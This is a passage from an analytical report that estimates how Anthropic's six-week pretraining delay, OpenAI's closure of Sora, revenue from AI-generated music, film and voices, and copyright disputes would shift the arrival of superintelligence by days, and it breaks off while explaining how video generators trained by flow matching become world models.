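On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

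*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later because of the pause. Both can be right, because six weeks could be a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still make very little difference to when anybody builds a dangerous model.

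Continued research makes up for most of the six-week delay. Anthropic's researchers keep finding better algorithms in November and December, and can use them in the run that starts in January. At 12x a year, effective compute grows by about a third in six weeks, so the late model can also be a better one. In the meantime, the chips that would have been used for pretraining can run experiments or improve existing models.

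Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks they must use the old one. If the new model would have made progress 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Lifland's model is much more detailed, but this calculation shows that its answer isn't absurd.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds a similar weakness in a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity. Unless the agreement also restricted research, algorithmic improvements would accumulate unused, and a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once and return to something close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's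 pretrained models are already good enough for a company to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher through the later stages of training alone, in which case limiting pretraining would do little to obstruct the most important route.

Anthropic's other commitments may have a larger effect. It has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about four weeks later.

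Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Using Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, a 10% cut in research labour slows algorithmic research by about 6% and overall progress by about 4%. If it lasted a year, that would cost two weeks, several times as much as the delayed training run. (The 10% is only an example.)

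Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can check that the company changed it. The post accepts that something changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That disclosure also makes the November announcement less surprising than the headlines suggested. Anyone who had read the prospectus should have made most of their small adjustment five weeks earlier.

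WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise does not show that investors thought the delay would help the company.

Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety hasn't improved enough by January. At the same 6%, a six-month delay would lose about 11 days. The loss would probably be larger, because by then Anthropic's researchers might also lack the model that would have followed this one.

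## The opening and closing of OpenAI's Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, which freed some chips for its best models. Reporters found out roughly what Sora cost, so one can estimate how much a creative product slows work toward superintelligence.

### From launch to closure

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. On 30 September 2025 it launched Sora 2, which OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes as more physically accurate than earlier systems and able to add matching dialogue and sound. It also launched an app that turned a typed description into a ten-second video in a few minutes. The videos could feature anyone who had uploaded their face and agreed to share it. The app was invitation-only but immediately reached the top of Apple's App Store. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according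 to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

Interest in Sora faded quickly. Many early videos featured famous characters or dead celebrities, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says the limits OpenAI then imposed removed some of the app's appeal. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts monthly downloads at about 3.3 million in November and 1 million in February.

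In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora videos and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The licence was to run for three years, according to *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026). Disney would have shown selected videos on its streaming service and become a major customer for OpenAI's other products.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and drop its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). The Disney deal ended before any money had been paid. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date outside developers would lose access.

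Sora may yet return in another form. *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (PYMNTS, 12 October 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was still in talks with a startup about access to the model. The startup is developing AI video for filmmakers, and its founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head, Bill Peebles. The startup would be able to customise the model heavily, though it was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the weights.

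### Why video costs more than text

A language model writes an ordinary answer in a few hundred pieces, each about the size of a short word. A video generator like Sora starts with a whole clip of random noise and cleans it up over many passes. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 240 pictures, and the model has to work on them together so that a ball thrown in one frame is in the right place in the next. It divides the clip into patches, each covering a small area for a short time, and in the simplest design it compares every patch with every other on every pass. A clip twice as long has twice as many patches, so it needs four times as many comparisons.

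Estimates of how much more it costs to generate video than text vary widely. The Week's *OpenAI* quotes an estimate that a ten-second clip costs 2,000 times as much as a text output, while Sacra estimates that video takes about 100 times the compute of text. Neither ratio means much by itself, because "text" could be a one-line reply or a long report.

Forbes estimated, according to Windows Central, that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time (8 to 10 minutes on four chips at once). At just under $2 an hour for each chip, the clip cost about $1.30. By Todd's figure, one H100 chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the same 40 minutes could have produced nearly seven hours of work from one of them.

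### Fifteen million dollars a day, or one

Forbes estimated that OpenAI was spending about $15 million a day on Sora videos, while Jin and Toonkel report that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. For scale, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), and Epoch AI estimates that it had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips that year. The chip numbers below assume that all the money was spent on renting H100s at $2 an hour.

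| | Forbes | Jin and Toonkel |
|---|---|---|
| Per day | $15 million spent | $1 million lost |
| Per year | $5.5 billion | $365 million |
| Compared with OpenAI's 2025 spending | 16% | 1% |
| H100 chips running all day | about 310,000 | about 21,000 |
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute | 18% | 1.2% |

Forbes multiplied the cost of a clip by a guess at how many clips people made. At $1.30 each, $15 million a day pays for about 11.5 million clips, or 2.6 for each of the 4.5 million users that Forbes assumed. The $1 million figure comes from one unnamed person "familiar with the matter" and is a loss, so it already accounts for any revenue Sora earned.

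Sora can't have earned anything like $14 million a day, so the number of users is the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Jin and Toonkel cite data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, in which Sora peaked at about a million users worldwide and later fell below 500,000. Kotaku takes these to be daily users. Forbes's figures work out at $3.33 per user per day, or less than $1.7 million a day for 500,000 users. The two estimates are compatible if Forbes was about right on the cost of a clip but greatly overestimated the number of clips.

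The lower figure is also much more consistent with the rest of OpenAI's business. In early 2026, Sora had slightly more than a million weekly users, compared with about 900 million for ChatGPT, according to Fast Company Middle East. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025. If Forbes's estimate were right, Sora would have used more than a third of the compute that served customers, with about a thousandth of ChatGPT's users.

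Even the lower figure, a loss of $1 million a day, is bad for a consumer app. Across 500,000 users, it comes to $2 per user per day, or $60 a month, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month. Users could make about five clips a day for free, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Jin and Toonkel don't say whether the loss includes developing new models, so Sora may have needed more of the chips than that figure suggests. Sora's researchers were about to start training a new video model for ChatGPT when OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled it. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for an earlier version, Sora Turbo, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, compared with 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ for the language model GPT-4o. That range is too wide to tell whether Sora Turbo took more or less computation to train than GPT-4o.

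### What OpenAI wanted the chips for

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the company closed Sora because it had to concentrate its compute on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He compared this to OpenAI's earlier decision to stop its robotics work and other projects so it could put everything into GPT-3.

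Other reporting suggests a less direct benefit to research. OpenAI had nearly finished a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips to run the coding and business products that would use it. Sora's chips came too late to do much for Spud's training, and many of them probably went to serving customers. That would still help research a little, since coding agents bring in revenue and OpenAI's own engineers use them, but less than giving the chips to researchers for experiments. Jin and Toonkel also report that the Sora team moved to longer-term work such as robotics, so language-model research didn't gain many extra people. (OpenAI says the team will go on building simulations of the physical world.)

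OpenAI had reasons besides chips to close Sora. Anthropic's coding tool was winning over software engineers, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. Sora had also drawn complaints about copyright and deepfakes, which were awkward for a company that hoped to go public. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) mentions a possible listing as soon as the fourth quarter. OpenAI later postponed the listing, citing public concern about the risks of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

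OpenAI might therefore have closed Sora even if it had had spare chips, but the shortage was real. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

### How many days the closure saved

Research and training had about half of OpenAI's compute, so if they had received all of the roughly 21,000 chips implied by the lower estimate, their compute would have grown by about 2.4%. At the 12x yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, that one-off gain equals about three and a half days of growth. The extra experiments might add two or three days for every year that researchers kept the chips. Using Forbes's figure, the one-off gain would be about six weeks.

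Both numbers overstate how much the closure helped research, because some of the chips went to customers. They also assume that OpenAI couldn't have rented more. If it could, keeping Sora would have cost about 1% of its budget and hardly slowed its research. OpenAI's compute is growing so fast that Sora's share would soon have been small anyway. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x a year, and at that pace spending rises by 1.2% in four days.

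The gain also went to a single company, so a few days gained at OpenAI might bring forward the arrival of superintelligence anywhere by only one or two days. A forecast that assigns one percentage point of probability to each month would change by less than a tenth of a point.

This arithmetic leaves out the attention of OpenAI's managers, which nobody has measured. A company losing its best customers to a competitor may gain more from executives who focus on one thing than from 21,000 chips. But after giving up Sora, the executives could easily have taken up another side project.

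### Could Sora have paid for more chips?

A popular product can also speed up research by bringing in money. If paid in cash, Disney's $1 billion would have covered losses of $1 million a day for 2.7 years of the three-year licence. Sora would nearly have paid for its own chips, even without counting what Disney might have spent as a customer. But Rahul M writes that Disney was to get its stake through stock warrants instead of a cash payment. If so, OpenAI would have had much less to spend.

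OpenAI had little trouble raising money elsewhere. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the company announced another $10 billion from investors alongside the closure, taking its funding round past $120 billion. Disney's $1 billion is roughly 0.1% of the $856 billion or so that OpenAI plans to spend on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Subscriptions wouldn't have helped much either. If all 500,000 users had paid $20 a month just for Sora, OpenAI would have collected $120 million a year, a third of the reported loss.

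The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* points out that Google and xAI continued working on video while OpenAI gave it up. Jin and Toonkel report that Google's Gemini grew popular with consumers while OpenAI fell behind in parts of the race, so a video generator can't have been much of a handicap for a company with Google's supply of chips. Anthropic never made a video generator and did very well. The most likely explanation is that video is a small enough expense for a leading company that the company's success depends mostly on other things.

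Whether a product like Sora slows or speeds research depends a good deal on how scarce chips are. During a shortage, every clip uses chip time that someone else needs. When chips are plentiful, the clip can run on an otherwise idle machine, and the user's payment helps to buy more machines. The shortage may have been easing by December. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) shows OpenAI spending faster than it had planned, but the same outlet also reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. If so, a startup that paid OpenAI for a revived Sora might help to fund research while taking little compute away from it.

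### Demand for generated video

Sora's falling numbers show that most people who tried the app didn't keep using it, even though they could use it for free, but this is weak evidence about generated video in general. Industry sources told Field that Sora had fallen behind competing models, and Sacra notes that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, where they already had accounts.

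Businesses were still interested in AI. After the deal collapsed, Disney was discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen possible partners. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that Katzenberg and Peebles planned to train their own video models and were talking to investors. According to Creative Bloq, the future of AI video may lie more in tools for studios than in memes.

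Sora's closure is better evidence about price than about whether creative AI has stopped improving. At 2026 costs, a mostly free video app for the public lost $60 a month on each user. If clips became ten times cheaper to make, that loss would shrink to about $6, which a $20 subscription could cover, and the same app could be a reasonable business.

### Was the closure a sign?

Some commentators took the closure as a hint that the AI boom was beginning to deflate. Altman's account suggests the opposite. He said that even three to six months earlier, he hadn't expected OpenAI's next models and agents to be so close to something "very big and important". The closure is slightly stronger evidence of confidence than an interview, because OpenAI gave up a famous product and a deal with Disney.

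The closing of Sora is only weak evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon, because a company with an unprofitable app, impatient investors and a strong competitor would often close the app anyway. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of superintelligence before 2030, and thinks OpenAI had a 50% chance of closing Sora if superintelligence is coming by then and a 45% chance if it isn't. The closing should raise the forecast to about 27%. Even that small increase was only reasonable in March, before outsiders had seen the models Altman was talking about.

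## Generated music, film and television

Sora lost money, but other companies' sales of generated songs, voices and video are growing. Some people expect that income to bring superintelligence closer. Their argument holds only if the revenue is substantial and reaches companies building frontier models, those companies spend it on compute for general AI, and the compute makes superintelligence arrive sooner. The weakest of these claims is that the revenue reaches companies building frontier models.

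People can easily overestimate the revenue from generated entertainment because the most striking figures count uploads. An uploaded song may have no listeners, and the maker of a generative tool may earn nothing from it even when people use it.

### Uploads and listening

The French streaming service Deezer has some of the best public data on AI-generated music, because it runs an AI detector on the music it receives. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, up from 75,000 in April. Just over a year earlier, the number was around 10,000, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*.

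The claim that AI accounts for over half of uploads is based on peak days. In April, Deezer received 75,000 AI tracks a day, which was 44% of the total, so it also received about 95,000 other tracks a day. If the number of other tracks held steady, AI's share on an average day in June was a little under half.

According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, fully generated music accounts for 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At the 85% rate, real listening to generated music makes up only 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

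The fraud works because streaming services generally pool subscribers' money and share it according to plays. A fraudster can upload a huge number of songs and have bots play each one a few times, so no single song attracts attention. The Decoder describes a man in North Carolina who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with hundreds of thousands of generated songs, which is only tens of dollars per song. The number of uploads therefore mostly reflects how cheap it has become to make a song, and is very weak evidence that superintelligence is near.

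Deezer leaves generated music out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its figures may understate how much people would listen if they came across more of it. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it gains when the industry worries about AI. Some generated acts have done better elsewhere. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV 2026* (Schomer, 2026) lists 14 of them, with about 522 million American streams between them by late February. The most popular, an R&B singer named Xania Monet created by Telisha Jones, had 117 million. Schomer considers this roughly normal for emerging artists. Assuming very roughly that a thousand streams pay $4, all 14 acts together had earned about $2 million.

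Many listeners have AI-generated music in their libraries without knowing it. In the survey described in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated tracks. Yet nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 brought at least one such track from another service. A single track in a library of thousands is enough to count, so the 57% figure measures how widely generated music has spread but gives little indication of how much people play it.

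### Film and television

Film and television companies don't have to disclose how much they use AI, so their use is harder to measure. Schomer lists seven notable partnerships between AI companies and studios or production companies up to March 2026. Six involve using AI tools in production, mostly for work before or after filming, such as storyboards and visual effects. Four of the seven are with Runway, a startup that specialises in generated video. Lionsgate, for example, had Runway train a private model on part of its film and television catalogue. Schomer concludes that AI video has not meaningfully displaced films and shows.

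AI may have changed Chinese short dramas, which are serials made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. Their producers work quickly on small budgets. 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that the number of short dramas active each day on the video platform Kuaishou grew by more than 350% between January and the autumn of 2026. The article credits AI with making them cheaper to produce, but it doesn't separate generated dramas from filmed ones.

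Surveys find very wide use of generative AI among creative workers. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86% of whom used it. Adobe sells such tools, and its count may include people who only occasionally remove an object from a photograph. In music, a *Rolling Stone* investigation cited by The Decoder found that leading producers and songwriters were using song generators but kept quiet about it for fear of a backlash.

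A lot of creative use is also unpaid. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), more than 80% of the Claude conversations that produce creative writing are personal, mostly fan fiction, worldbuilding and poetry, and only 13% are for work. Some hobbyists pay for a subscription, but many would probably subscribe anyway.

### Who earns the money

Companies that specialise in generated media do have substantial revenue. The figures below are annualized and come from different months.

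| Company | Main product | Annualized revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voices, also music | $700 million | November 2026 |
| Kling | Video | about $500 million | April–June 2026 |
| Suno | Songs | about $300 million | Earlier in 2026 |
| Runway | Video | over $200 million | September 2026 |

The ElevenLabs figure comes from a press report relayed by Noizii's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026). Kuaishou owns most of Kling, whose figure is four times the quarterly revenue of more than 850 million yuan reported in TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). The figure for Suno, which has more than two million paying subscribers, comes from The Business Times' *AI startup Suno's new tool puts music to spoken word*, and the Runway figure comes from 钛媒体's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*. Midjourney, an image generator,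 is privately owned and doesn't publish accounts.

The four companies in the table earn about $1.7 billion a year between them. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic $17 billion, a combined annual rate of $108 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The four companies' revenue is about 1.6% of that, even including the voices ElevenLabs sells for many purposes besides entertainment.

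The specialists also appear to be growing more slowly than the frontier companies, whose revenue was growing 5.5-fold in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. ElevenLabs' revenue rose from $600 million in September to $700 million in November, a pace of about 2.5x a year. Kling's revenue rose by about 30% between the first and second quarters, or nearly 3x a year, according to CIW News' *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round*. DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* reports that brokers then expected no growth in the third quarter. If these rates continue, generated media will matter less to AI companies' finances each year, even as its sales increase.

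The specialists spend most of their money on staff, licences and their own models, so it doesn't reach a frontier company. They also rent chips, and a cloud company such as Google or Microsoft may put its profit from the rentals towards general AI. If a quarter of the $1.7 billion went towards general AI, which is probably too high, it would add $0.4 billion a year, or about 0.4% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

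ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is an exception because it develops both general-purpose models and a video generator, Seedance. DoNews claims that Seedance reaches nearly 95% of the short-drama industry, a figure from a commentary column, and that ByteDance plans about 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) of capital spending a year. Without revenue figures for Seedance, it is impossible to tell how much of that spending its customers pay for.

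OpenAI is the easiest frontier company to make an estimate for. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia accounts for 7.8% of messages from individual ChatGPT accounts in the second quarter. These include requests to analyse or find images as well as make them, and many have nothing to do with music, film or television. The share is probably lower for OpenAI as a whole, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, where creative use is presumably rarer. Applying 7.8% to all of OpenAI's revenue gives $780 million in the third quarter, or 2.9% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

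This leaves out creative writing, which would raise the share somewhat. It also leaves out Google, whose video generator competes with Kling and Runway, but Google can pay for much of its compute with profits from its enormous existing business.

### From a share of the money to a number of days

The date effect depends on how quickly growth in compute would make up for the lost money. Let s be the share of the money for compute that creative uses supply, and let g be the factor by which compute grows each year. If companies lost the creative income for good, they would have 1 − s times as much compute as before at any given date. They reach the old level T years late, where

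(1 − s) × g^T = 1, so T = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

If s is 5% and g is 3, T is 0.047 years, or about 17 days. A g of 3 matches Kwa's estimate for compute and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's compute spending.

The delay in reaching a given ability is shorter because better algorithms partly offset it. With g at 12, the yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, the delay is seven and a half days instead of 17.

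| Share of the money (s) | Where the share comes from | Delay in reaching a given amount of compute | Delay in reaching a given ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A quarter of the specialists' revenue | 1.3 days | 0.6 days |
| 2.0% | OpenAI's multimedia use, as a share of the two companies' spending | 7 days | 3 days |
| 2.9% | The same, as a share of their revenue | 10 days | 4 days |
| 5.0% | An assumption, for comparison | 17 days | 7.5 days |
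| 7.8% | OpenAI's multimedia share, applied to the whole industry | 27 days | 12 days |

The 2.0% and 2.9% rows differ because OpenAI spends much more than it earns. The two companies spent about $38.5 billion in the quarter, which exceeded revenue by $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. The $780 million of creative income is 2.0% of their combined spending and 2.9% of their combined revenue. The 2.0% figure applies if investors would have put in the same amount without the creative income, and the 2.9% figure applies if they would have cut their funding in proportion.

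Three or four days is probably an overestimate, because serving creative customers also uses chips. If serving them costs half of what they pay, only the other half can go towards research, and the delay falls to around two days. Some of them would also keep their ChatGPT subscriptions if it stopped making pictures. The whole effect could reasonably be between half a day and twelve days, and is most likely between one and four. For a forecaster who assigns each month a probability of about one percentage point, four days corresponds to 0.13 of a point.

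The same loss causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. If compute grew only 50% a year, as it might after 2030, a 2.9% loss would delay reaching a given amount of compute by 26 days instead of 10. But money would no longer limit the supply of chips, and AI companies with other customers would buy the chips no longer needed for video.

To bring a given level of AI ability forward by a month, creative uses would have to supply about 18% of the money for compute. At OpenAI and Anthropic's present revenue, that would be nearly $20 billion a year, more than ten times what the four specialists earn. Wendel cites a study by CISAC, an international body for collecting societies, which estimated that AI could put up to €4 billion of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Even if AI companies captured all of that, it would equal only a few per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic already earn.

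### Lawsuits, settlements and licences

Generated music has also brought AI companies many lawsuits, which could slow progress if they made training data much more expensive. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its competitor Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both startups the following month. The companies announced partnerships without disclosing payment amounts. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in October 2026, and more than 1,800 independent artists support class actions against the two startups, according to Khaleej Times' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

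The settlements changed the startups' products a good deal. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Suno released new models, called v6, developed with Warner, BMG and Believe, and said it would retire all its earlier ones. Under the agreements, Suno must limit how many songs its users download, and Udio must prevent downloads entirely. Schomer thought training only on licensed music might make the output worse. Investors still put more than $400 million into Suno in June, at more than twice its November valuation.

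Frontier AI companies face similar claims over text. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023 and again in January 2026, the second time also suing Dario Amodei personally. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society, finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright by training on lyrics and by reproducing them.

The largest known sum is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in September 2025, or about $3,000 a book, for roughly half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the payment was for piracy and doesn't set a price for training. Anthropic earned $1.5 billion every eight days in the third quarter of 2026.

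The formula for lost income also applies to licence fees. If a new law made frontier companies spend 5% of their compute budgets on licences every year, they would reach a given amount of compute 17 days later and a given level of ability about a week later. A court order to destroy a frontier model could delay a company much longer, because it might have to repeat months of training. Its competitors could carry on if the order didn't apply to them.

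High fees would also matter more if songs and scripts were irreplaceable for training frontier models, but this seems unlikely. A collection of 100 million songs with 300 words of lyrics each would contain 30 billion words, less than 0.3% of the well over ten trillion words on which developers train large models. Half a million screenplays of 25,000 words each would add 12.5 billion. Good dialogue may be more useful per word than an average web page, and a model trained without any would probably write worse fiction, but recent gains in mathematics and coding have come largely from training on problems with checkable answers.

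Music recordings matter little to a company that doesn't make a music generator. A developer of coding agents would hardly notice losing access to all of them. Suno needs them, which is why record companies could make it retire its models. The importance of film footage is harder to judge. It shows how objects move, but so do home videos and footage from cars and robots, and Hollywood's films are a small and heavily edited part of that supply.

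The studios haven't tried hard to restrict training. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have sued Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax over recognisable characters in generated images and video. But the studios did not sue over the use of screenplays as training data when the Writers Guild of America asked them to. Schomer suggests that they want to avoid expensive cases against wealthy technology companies that are, or may become, their partners. Studios that want cheaper visual effects also have little reason to harm the companies that sell them.

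### Unions, audiences and voters

Unions can limit what studios do with AI, but their contracts don't bind the companies that develop it. The agreements that ended the 2023 Hollywood strikes required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica, and barred them from making writers use AI. When the company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, in Zurich in September 2025, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA said she was a computer-generated character, not an actor. If the unions kept every such character off the screen, AI companies would lose some potential customers, but those customers supply very little of the money for frontier training.

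Audiences have become more hostile to generated media as it has spread. In Schomer's surveys, Americans said whether knowing that music was made with generative AI would make them more or less interested in it. In May 2025, the less interested outnumbered the more interested by 13 percentage points. By November the gap was 20 points, and among the youngest listeners it had grown from 6 to 16. In Deezer's survey a year later, only 37% of Americans considered AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points from 2025.

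How hostile people are depends on what they think AI is replacing. In Deezer's eight-country survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a whole track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Schomer finds that film and television viewers are on balance comfortable with AI visual effects and dubbing, and least comfortable with synthetic actors. These attitudes favour tools that professionals use out of sight, which is how studios and record producers mostly seem to use AI already.

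People who dislike generated songs may still play them if they can't recognise them, and in an earlier Deezer test 97% of people couldn't. Labelling the songs would give that dislike a greater commercial effect. Of those surveyed in 2026, 80% want both generated and AI-assisted music to be labelled, and the main record-industry bodies are campaigning for this. Deezer is adding a switch that removes generated music from search results, while the streaming service TIDAL plans not to pay royalties on it and Bandcamp has banned it. Such measures could badly hurt people who earn royalties from generated songs. Suno would be less affected because its subscribers pay to make songs, whether or not anyone else hears them.

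Creative workers could slow general AI the most through politics. More than 11,500 people and organisations answered a British government consultation on copyright and AI in 2025. Of those who used its online form, 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's preferred plan, which would have let companies train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. The 88% figure shows a government that the opposition is well organised, but it doesn't measure British opinion, because people who feel strongly are the most likely to answer a consultation.

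Famous musicians and actors can also make people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to copyright. If that dislike strengthened local campaigns against data centres enough to leave companies with 3% less compute, it would cancel out creative customers' entire contribution in the table's 2.9% row. Nobody has measured such an effect, and most people who object to a data centre are probably concerned about electricity prices, water or noise. Still, a slowdown of this size is at least as plausible as the speed-up from revenue, so the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

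### How the effect could be larger

Revenue from creative uses would understate their importance if many people start using AI by generating pictures and songs. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in a year, spiking in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator. OpenAI says multimedia is also the fastest-growing use in 2026, following another image model that April, but its 7.8% share is not much above the previous year's.

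About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. If a tenth of them first came to make pictures, would never have subscribed otherwise, and pay $20 a month, they bring in $600 million a quarter. That is 2.2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue and worth about three more days. Much of that money may already be counted in the estimate above, since some of these people still use ChatGPT mainly for pictures. OpenAI could test this by comparing people who joined in the weeks after an image release with people who joined at other times. If the first group stayed longer and more of them went on to pay for other uses, more revenue should be attributed to creative AI than its share of messages implies.

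Generated media might make investors more enthusiastic about AI as a whole, since a film clip is easier to appreciate than a mathematical proof. Investors have backed companies that specialize in it: Kling raised about 19 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) at a valuation of $18 billion, and ElevenLabs was reportedly discussing a valuation of $33 billion in November. But investors who buy a share of Kling have less to invest in a frontier company, and Anthropic's share sale succeeded even though it had no video or music generator. The case would be stronger if frontier companies' backers cited creative products as a reason to invest, or if funding for general AI consistently rose after popular creative products launched.

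Demand for chips is the most concrete of these possibilities. 每经网 reports that Kuaishou expects capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mostly on computing capacity for Kling and other large models. That is nearly eight times Kling's annual revenue. Orders like these could encourage chipmakers to build more factories, and frontier companies would later benefit from the extra supply.

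Kuaishou's 26 billion yuan is about $3.8 billion, which is less than 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. During a shortage, such an order helps only if it later adds more chips for general AI than it takes away now, and frontier companies' own demand was already giving chipmakers plenty of reason to expand. Evidence that generated entertainment had increased the supply would have to be something like a long-term contract from video companies that paid for a factory nobody would otherwise have built. Kuaishou instead plans to rent more of Kling's computing power from now on, having made most of its purchases in the first half of the year.

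## Genie 3 and learning from video

Customers who pay for generated video help fund chips, but this probably brings superintelligence only a few days closer. The research behind video generators could matter far more if an AI has to watch the world to understand it. Google DeepMind has made this case for Genie 3, a world model it announced in August 2025. A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions.

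### How a video generator becomes a world model

Developers usually train a video generator by adding noise to real clips and having the model undo the damage. In one common version, flow matching, each training example blends a clip z with random noise ε:

x = (1 − σ)z + σε

The clip is clean when σ is 0 and pure noise when σ is 1. The model receives x, along with an opening frame or a text description, and predicts ε − z, the direction from the clip to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new clip, the model takes a few steps in the opposite direction.

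*Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model gets the lowest squared error by predicting the average outcome given everything it has received. If the opening frames show a swinging lamp, and physics fixes where the lamp goes next, the best prediction follows physics, even though the training includes nothing explicit about gravity. But a model can also do well on familiar scenes by imitating similar clips, so a low error doesn't show whether it has learned to follow physics or only to imitate.

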